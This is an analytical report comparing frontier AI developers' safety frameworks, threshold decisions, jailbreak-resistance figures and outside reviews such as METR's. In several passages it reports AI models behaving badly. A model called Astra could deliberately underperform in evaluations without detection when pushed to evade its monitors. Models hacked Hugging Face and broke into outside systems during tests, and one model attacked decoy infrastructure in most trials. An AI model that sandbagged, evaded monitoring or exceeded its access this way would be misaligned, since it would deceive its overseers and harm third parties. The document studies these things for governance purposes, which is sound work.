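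For example, the developer of the invented model Heron might release it with no extra safeguards after the trial with biology graduates. The developer may have broken its promise, or it may have sincerely judged that the help the graduates got was not "substantial". An outsider who sees only the release and the framework can't tell which.

The grades measure whether a commitment is present and firm, so a company can earn full credit for a threshold that is far too high. They also depend on judgement. The graders found that no company set a measurable bar for its safeguards against misuse, but xAI's framework allows deployment only if a model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which looks a lot like a measurable bar. Good drafting also raises a grade. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*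 (2025), which covers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D.

### One element, two promises

A simple way to compare two clauses is to ask what evidence would show that the company had broken each one. METR marks both Microsoft and Google DeepMind as covering the timing of evaluations. The table shows when each company promised to reassess a model after its first assessment, in the versions of their frameworks that METR studied.

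| | Microsoft | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| When it must reassess a model | "at least every six months" | If the model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" |
| What would count as a breach | Seven months pass without a new assessment | The company deploys a better version without a new assessment, and the improvement was "material" |
| What an outsider would need | The dates of two assessments | Test results for both versions, and agreement on what "material" means |

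Microsoft's clause is easier to enforce than Google DeepMind's because an outsider could tell from the dates alone whether Microsoft had missed a six-monthly assessment. To show that Google DeepMind had broken its rule, the outsider would first have to establish the meaning of a word that the company itself chose. This doesn't make Microsoft's clause the better safety measure. Its assessment is only a screening test to decide whether a model needs a closer look, and the company could do it on time but badly. Google DeepMind's rule may fit the purpose of testing more closely, because it ties testing to changes in the model, which is where new danger would come from.

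The differences are larger for halting development, the most drastic step a framework can require. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt when a model reaches the "Critical" level, until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. To show a breach, an observer would need to know that OpenAI had classed a model as Critical, had not yet specified those safeguards and controls, and had continued developing the model. OpenAI published the first of these facts about Astra, but the other two are mostly visible only inside the company.

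Meta promised to stop if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The promise doesn't apply if a competitor's model can already do the same thing. OpenAI could therefore be obliged to stop in a case where Meta would be free to continue with an equally dangerous model. To prove that Meta broke its promise, someone would have to show that no other tool on the market enables the same scenario.

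NVIDIA's policy refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". NVIDIA decides what is necessary, so it is hard to think of any evidence of a breach, other than a discovery that the company had no means of pausing at all. METR gives all three companies the same tick in its count.

Precise promises can be undemanding too. xAI promised to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the test result can check that promise, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would meet it.

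### Choosing which version to compare

Two companies revised their frameworks while the graders were at work. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed it to having outsiders attack its safeguards. In the August version, xAI wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds for automated AI research as a substantial acceleration of progress, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In the next version it kept "substantially" and removed the figure. The graders lowered several of the two companies' marks and pointed out that neither company had explained the changes. Google DeepMind may have removed the figure because it had learned that it was a poor measure or because it wanted more leeway, and the text doesn't show which.

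Google DeepMind's revision also contains one of the few clear cases of textual convergence, observed in the same company at two dates. The new version, unlike the previous one, let the company consider how much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar provisions, so the change made the three frameworks more alike by allowing a third company to relax its standards if others did.

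Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training of any model as capable as one that needed stronger security, until that security was in place. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February, dropped that commitment. It lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

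Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that they had them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. If he is right about the pressure, that is a serious argument against strict triggers, because they can corrupt the tests meant to set them off.

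The critics see the change as a promise dropped when keeping it became burdensome. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Karnofsky and a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient. Both sides still think a promise to pause is hard to keep while competitors keep going. Gallagher concludes that outsiders should write the standards and check compliance, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that having third parties govern all frontier developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. The two sides disagree about whether a company should keep its promise in the meantime.

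A little of the commitment remains. In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can greatly accelerate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. To prove a breach, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic believed about other companies' unreleased models. Even so, someone filling in METR's table could reasonably keep the tick for halting development.

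Anthropic has revised the new policy four times since February, in both directions:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as Anthropic explained in its notes on the change.
- Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.
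- Version 3.3, in May, narrowed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to models that could stand in for scarce world-class specialists.
- Version 3.4, in July, required the company to disclose when it redacts a public risk report, but also reduced the number of staff who must receive the unredacted one, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed most. In version 2.2, its lower level was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In version 3.0, it became a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, the company has crossed the threshold if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive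 cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling of progress that plausibly comes from automation and looks likely to lead to further acceleration. A speedup from AI tools does not cross the threshold if other factors cancel it out. Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anyone comparing that decision with another company's, or with Anthropic's decisions a year earlier, has to check which wording was in force.

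Both text studies examined version 2.2, so Anthropic's leading score of 34% is for a policy the company has since replaced. Nine months after removing a promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A reader might have expected the removal to make pauses less likely.

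### Choosing which document to compare

Some companies have two frameworks in force. In December 2025, just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI has both a Frontier Governance Framework and a Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic says it keeps the two documents separate so that the voluntary policy can concentrate on the measures Anthropic considers most important, without growing to cover every legal duty. The documents also define "catastrophic risk" differently. The voluntary policy uses the plain meaning, such as a threat to human existence or to the stability of global systems. California's law sets a much lower threshold, measured in casualties and dollars of damage. A company could sensibly want different rules for these two levels of risk.

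Gallagher is more critical. She says the compliance document is much thinner and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If so, the compliance document requires little of Anthropic, and the detailed promises are in a document the state can't enforce. She expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance document would probably pass it, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to pass.

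Anthropic explains why there are two documents, but not why the legally binding one is less specific, if Gallagher's description is fair. A likelier explanation is that California's fines give companies a reason to make vague promises. Gallagher also reports the opposing view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers it a strength that the law prescribes so little, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards.

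Whether frameworks appear to converge can depend on which documents are compared. Compliance documents must all address the ten matters on California's list, so they will probably look alike. Voluntary policies can differ more and are better evidence of what a company intends, but the company can rewrite them as it likes. The graders had to choose between the two for Anthropic and used the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. That choice is reasonable for judging ambition but probably wrong for judging what a court could hold Anthropic to.

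### What the texts establish by themselves

A dated text establishes what a company had promised on a given day. Anyone alleging a breach needs that text, and comparing successive versions shows which promises the company later weakened or withdrew.

The texts also reliably show what the frameworks leave out. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and none scored above 10% on having a process to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. The frameworks were more alike in these omissions than in most of what they contained. Anthropic has since partly filled the first omission. Under its current policy, it will not restrict what outside reviewers of its risk reports publish, apart from confidential information. Whether other companies make the same promise will be a fair test of textual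 convergence, because there is a known date at which none of them had made it.

On present evidence, the frameworks have converged in their headings, but it is doubtful that their commitments have. Where companies have demonstrably moved in the same direction, in the revisions by xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, they have often given themselves more discretion.

None of this shows what the companies do. The graders acknowledged that they may have underrated companies that do more than they write down and overrated companies that write well but don't follow through. They added that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits. Reading the texts more carefully would not help, because a company that exceeds a vague promise and one that ignores it can publish the same words.

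## Published decisions on whether a model has crossed a threshold

A company shows what the vague words in its framework mean when it applies them to a real model and publishes the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of these decisions since 2025 to form a chronological record. If the two companies were converging in how they manage risk, we might expect them to reach similar verdicts on similar evidence. However, they apply different thresholds, and a company can have strong reasons to prefer one verdict to another.

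### From test results to a verdict

Developers usually start with automated tests, which are easy enough to repeat on every version of a model. A low score can be enough to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, because a model that fails the textbook version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one. A high score is much less conclusive, since the model may have seen the answers in training, or the test may be easier than a real attack. The developer then needs slower tests, such as trials with human participants or experts trying the model on realistic targets. Finally, someone has to judge whether the combined evidence meets the framework's description of the threshold.

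OpenAI followed this sequence with Astra. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the solutions had been in the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that took control of the host computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

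A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The evidence OpenAI described comes from V8, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI wrote that it based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole, which seems reasonable, but it still had to judge whether those targets were enough to infer "many", and a company that wanted a different answer could have called the evidence too narrow.

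Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. A newer worry is that a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI otherwise found Astra better behaved than its predecessor. A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold is less reliable if evaluators cannot tell whether the model failed a task on purpose.

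When the evidence remains ambiguous, the company has to choose which mistake it would rather make. "Cannot rule out" is the usual label for this situation, but the label doesn't determine what the company does next. Anthropic has resolved the same kind of doubt in different ways:

- For known biological and chemical weapons, it acts as though its models have crossed the threshold.
- For automated AI research, Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Its determination was nevertheless that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed.
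- For harmful manipulation, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range associated with a threshold. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive", because the test seemed too easy to distinguish strong models and used simulated people as targets.

Companies may have good reasons to treat weapons more cautiously than manipulation. But a reader who knows only that a company was uncertain can't predict whether it will announce that a model has crossed a threshold.

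### The record since 2025

The first important decisions concerned biology. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons, though it did not declare that the model had done so. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also dates Anthropic's first deployment of models with these safeguards to that month. Anthropic was still using similar wording in August 2026, when it said it was acting as though its models could significantly assist people seeking such weapons, according to a news item on the investment platform Webull.

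OpenAI took a similar course. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and outlined stronger safeguards, as it recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A month later it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definitive evidence. Both companies had rated their earlier models below the corresponding thresholds. Within about two months of each other, both began to apply stronger protections before they had proof of danger. This is some of the better evidence for convergence in practice, though it concerns only two companies and one kind of risk.

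The main published decisions at the two companies since then run as follows.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Treated as crossed |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated AI research | Not crossed, but harder to rule out |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Automated AI research | Not crossed, with less confidence |
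| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Novel biological and chemical weapons | Not crossed |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Cannot rule out |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic, models up to 15 July | Automated AI research | Not crossed |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Crossed |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Automated AI research | Not crossed, but uncertain |
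| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, the company's overall progress | Automated AI research | Met, on expected progress |

OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions moved up a level in about six months. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High, though according to Gallagher, critics dispute whether OpenAI then applied the safeguards its framework required. In its first warning about Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Its firm verdict followed 25 days later, and it released Astra two days after that.

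Until November, Anthropic decided each time that its models had not crossed the AI research threshold, but its confidence fell steadily. Its hedges gave readers more warning of the November decision than the verdicts did. *Overview*, an outside summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic was less confident in its April verdict than in any earlier one. Anthropic itself described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks.

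The published record is less clear for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that further tests had confirmed the update was safe to launch. Neither answer was a published threshold decision on the updated mode. A company's statement that a model is safe doesn't establish whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has one that safeguards contain.

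xAI's framework sets a numerical limit on the MASK test of honesty, which should make some decisions almost automatic, but someone still has to decide which models the limit covers. Gallagher reports that xAI considered it inapplicable to a model designed for coding. Under Meta's framework, a published verdict of "not crossed" could mean either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that it has one that other companies' models also have.

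### The same model under two thresholds

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 lists several cyber outcomes that the company wants to prevent. One of them closely resembles part of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

| | OpenAI, Critical | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels | Finds and reliably exploits critical unknown flaws |
| Targets | Many hardened, critical real-world systems | Popular software that follows good security practice |
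| Human involvement | None | None, since the process is automated |
| Race with defenders | No condition | The model succeeds before defenders can find and fix the flaws |
| Other available tools | No condition | The model must "uniquely enable" the outcome |

A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

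If Meta had built Astra and obtained the same test results, it would have had to ask whether defenders, who may have strong AI models of their own, would have fixed the flaws first, and whether a competitor's model could do the same thing. If a competitor's model could, Meta could report that Astra had not crossed its threshold, while OpenAI reported that it had. Both would have applied their frameworks correctly. Meta's test also becomes harder to meet as other companies advance, so a model that would have crossed the threshold in March might not cross it in September. OpenAI's definition of the ability does not depend on competitors in this way.

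The thresholds for biology seem closer together. *AI and Biological Risk*, an article in a forecasting newsletter, says OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks differ slightly, and considers the two companies' published evaluations of biological risk the most thorough so far. But companies with similar thresholds may still reach different decisions, because they also choose the tests. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that decision and pointed out that the decision depended on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA design task from May 2026, published with an earlier model.

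Human trials are probably better evidence than automated tests, but outsiders can seldom repeat them. If one company ran a trial with skilled virologists, another relied on an automated test, and both concluded "not crossed", we could infer little about whether their models were equally safe. Verdicts from a single company are easier to compare, as long as it keeps the threshold and the tests the same. That is hard to do, and Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an example.

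### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic worries that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose track of what their models are doing and safety work falls behind. Under its current policy, the company can meet the threshold either with a model that could replace its researchers or by doubling the pace of progress across all its models. The second route compares two rates of progress:

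$$r = \frac{\text{progress in one year}}{\text{progress in one year at the baseline pace}}$$

A company that makes two years of baseline progress in one year has $r = 2$. According to Zinner, Anthropic compares its pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

Whether a company's progress has doubled can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a company gained 10 points on an index in 2024, 13 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. Its pace in 2026 was double that of 2024. But if human ingenuity caused the faster progress in 2025, then 2025 is the proper baseline, and the ratio is only about 1.5. The company therefore can't say whether progress has doubled until it knows why progress sped up in 2025.

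Anthropic has faced this problem since at least the spring. According to *Overview*, the system card for Mythos Preview reported that progress on a broad index of benchmark scores had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the bend in the curve. Most of that range is above two, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes since the previous report.

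In the August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it did not show how close Anthropic's own estimate was to the threshold.

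In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low. As Zinner notes, METR added that most of the relevant researchers, both its own and Anthropic's, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. In May, METR had concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

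On the same day in November, METR released a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff work on the study for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

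The main public measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the same kind of benchmark index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either earlier measurements had understated Anthropic's progress, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the central estimate, about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 would be due to AI and the rest to people, computing power and other causes.

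These figures fall on both sides of two, so they don't settle the question. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate of about 1.7, from an Anthropic system card, rose to about 1.9 once METR included recent unreleased models. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, after reading the study and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed its threshold.

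Anthropic's own conclusion came within a week, in two documents that at first seem to contradict each other. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed a draft prospectus for its first public sale of shares, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Zinner reports that Anthropic announced in it that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

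Both statements can be true. The system card is about a single model, which by Anthropic's account does not seem close to replacing its researchers, while the filing is about the company's pace. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. For example, if the company's pace today is 1.9 times the baseline and it has good reason to forecast 2.3 next year, the doubling counts even if no existing model has crossed a threshold.

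Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores measure research that the company has already finished, so a company that waited for them would act late. Anthropic warned in its original filing, on 26 October, that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. This makes Anthropic's earlier verdicts less reliable, because it may have published "not crossed" when the threshold had been crossed.

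The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic's forecasts for future models are among the material that METR could not share. The filing doesn't identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. For a decision this important, a few sentences in a prospectus are a poor substitute for the evidence OpenAI published about Astra, which at least lets readers compare the tests with the definition.

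The choice of document may also have influenced the verdict. Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. Investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have reason to disclose a threshold that it has probably met. A system card for a new product creates less legal pressure to disclose. Outsiders without access to the deliberations cannot tell how much this mattered.

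### Whether strict triggers bias the verdicts

Holden Karnofsky described a pressure to declare dangerous abilities absent. This pressure could bias a verdict without anyone lying. Staff who interpret ambiguous test results know which verdict would stop the company, so they may ask for one more test or read a vague word narrowly.

If he is right, a company's written policy affects the evidence that outsiders use to judge its practice. Two companies could have equally capable models, and the one with the stricter promise would report fewer threshold crossings and look safer. If all companies loosened their promises, their published decisions might become more candid and more alike, and outsiders could mistake this for better risk management.

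Karnofsky's argument calls for some caution because it supports a change his own company made. But it is also awkward for a safety-minded company to admit, which is some reason to believe it. The public record allows a few rough checks of it.

One question is whether companies avoid announcing a crossing when doing so would hurt them. OpenAI's first warning about Astra is good evidence that they sometimes announce one anyway. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework and carries its most drastic obligations. On 7 August, before Astra's safeguards were ready, the company admitted that the model might have reached Critical. It could have waited for more tests. However, OpenAI models had already hacked Hugging Face, so missing a danger would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI confirmed the crossing on the same day that it said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release,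 when admitting it would do the company much less harm.

The biology decisions of 2025 fit Karnofsky's account a little better. Both companies acted on weak evidence when they could respond by adding protections and still release the model. That suggests the pressure depends less on how strict a promise is than on how much the company would lose by keeping it. A promise to add a filter is strict too, but it gives people little reason to ignore evidence that a model has crossed the threshold.

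Anthropic had little to gain from deciding in February that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold. If the model had crossed it, the policy would have required Anthropic to explain the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had mitigated them. Anthropic was already doing much of this work, because it had promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one with the decision.

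Anthropic announced a crossing nearly nine months after version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause in February 2026. Before that announcement it published several more negative verdicts, including one in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which reported that the model did not cross the AI research threshold. Over the same months the models improved, and Anthropic rewrote the threshold and prepared to sell shares. Any of these changes could explain the new verdict, so the timing is consistent with Karnofsky's argument but is a weak test of whether removing the commitment made Anthropic readier to announce a crossing.

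The most useful check is to have someone without a stake in the answer look at the same evidence. METR did this for the July models, and most of its researchers leaned towards the same verdict as Anthropic. In an earlier review, METR had access to the internal evidence behind the ruling that Opus 4 had not passed an autonomy threshold. The November review suggests that any bias was too small to change the July verdict, at least in METR's view. But METR objected to how Anthropic presented the result. Pressure on a company may be easier to detect in what it emphasises or how it rounds a number than in its verdict.

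Pressure can also lead a company to change the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, when a model technically crosses it in an apparently harmless way. He also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, companies' conduct depends less on thresholds than the verdicts suggest, and more on their own judgement of the danger. Anthropic's revisions to its AI research threshold are compatible with this, but they also made an unclear definition clearer, and Anthropic still announced that it had met the latest version.

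If crossing a threshold had weaker consequences, companies might be more honest in their verdicts, but those verdicts would also be less informative about practice. An admission that requires nothing of a company is no evidence that it would act on one that required a lot. *Section 2*, another outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes Anthropic's policy since version 3.0 as placing less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. That may suit the ambiguous evidence better, but there will be fewer clear verdicts to compare with OpenAI's.

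A fairer comparison would keep the strict consequences but have an outside team decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The team could take one model from each company, run the same tests on both and apply both companies' thresholds to the results. If the team agreed with each company about its own model, differences in the public record would mostly come from how the companies define their thresholds. If it kept finding crossings that the companies had denied, mainly where a crossing would have had burdensome consequences, Karnofsky's argument would be much stronger. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders this kind of access, but nobody has published such a comparison across companies.

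## Safeguard and risk reports, and what outside reviewers found

Once a developer treats a capability threshold as crossed, its framework usually requires it to protect the model, and much of what it publishes next describes those protections. A developer can make three different claims about a safeguard, such as the filter that scans conversations with the invented model Heron for questions about dangerous pathogens. The developer might claim only that the filter exists. It might claim that the filter is effective, for example that it stops 92% of the dangerous requests in a test. Or it might claim that the protection is sufficient, meaning that the remaining risk is acceptable with the filter and its other safeguards in place.

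Someone with access to the servers can quickly confirm that a filter exists. Finding out how well it works requires a test, and the result depends on who wrote the dangerous requests and how hard they tried to get past the filter. To judge whether the filter is enough, the developer also has to estimate how many people want dangerous help and what they could do with the answers that get through. It then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no test can settle. Two developers could therefore run the same filter with the same success rate and disagree about whether it is enough.

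### The figures for Astra

OpenAI made all three claims in its 1 September announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level. On existence, it described several layers of safeguards: training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that look for misuse) and later detection of abuse that the first two missed. On effectiveness, it reported results from cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to get a model to drop its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On sufficiency, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

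The share of requests that Astra failed to refuse was 8.5%, down from 41%, so failures fell by almost four-fifths. That is a large improvement, but whether 8.5% is low enough depends partly on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be:

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt independently had a $p = 0.085$ chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request will probably refuse a similar one, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The 91.5% also seems to describe only the model's own refusals, so a request that got past them would still face the classifiers. The announcement gave no figure for all the layers together and left further detail to the system card.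 A reader can conclude from it that one layer improved a great deal, but not how often a determined attacker would succeed against the whole system.

OpenAI also tested what Astra does when nobody is misusing it. Models were given the hardest tasks from a hacking exercise and could attack decoy infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in $N$ tests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about $3/N$, so even 100 tests without a failure would be compatible with a rate of about 3%.

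### Safeguards that were switched off

Anthropic's May 2025 report on activating its ASL-3 protections mostly described which safeguards existed rather than how well they worked. ASL-3 was the third of the AI Safety Levels in the company's policy at the time. The safeguards included classifiers that check conversations for help with biological and similar weapons, and more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the model's weights. A research paper from earlier that year reported that, in tests on an older model, a version of the classifiers cut successful jailbreaks from 86% of attempts to 4.4%.

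Anthropic's 4.4% and Astra's 8.5% come from different tests, so they don't show that Anthropic's protection was about twice as good. Anthropic tested classifiers against questions about weapons, while OpenAI tested a model's refusals of hacking requests, and each company wrote its own attacks. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. Until developers adopt something like that, rates from different companies mostly can't be compared.

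Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biological classifiers had not run on 133 million chats by its contractors over eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the document, though most coverage led with something else. During those months, the 2025 report did not describe everything Anthropic did with its models.

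Testing has left a similar gap at both companies. OpenAI wrote that retrospective tests suggest its product safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, but those safeguards evidently weren't protecting the models that carried it out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, and they were running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests. Some of the worst known accidents of 2026 therefore happened in settings that the published figures for safeguards didn't cover.

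### Anthropic's risk report and roadmap

A risk report is an extended argument for sufficiency. The one that Anthropic published in August runs to 186 pages and deals with three dangers: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic divided its case on misalignment into eight claims, which together are supposed to show that the risk is low. They include the following:

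- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
- Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that nobody has detected is "very unlikely".
- If a model is misaligned in a known way, or only in certain situations, Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe.
- If the misalignment is pervasive and hidden, Anthropic is only "somewhat likely" to prevent one.

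An appendix describes Anthropic's monitoring of internal use and how it evaluated that monitoring, so the report also covers whether the monitoring exists and how well it works. The layout lets critics accept six of the claims and dispute the other two, but wording such as "somewhat likely" is less helpful to them because it could mean 55% or 75%.

Anthropic included a good deal of information that could count against it. It listed ways it might be wrong, such as its models having stronger covert capabilities than it believed. Mowshowitz discusses a series of its admissions, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, though Claude's review is of limited use for judging whether Claude can be trusted.

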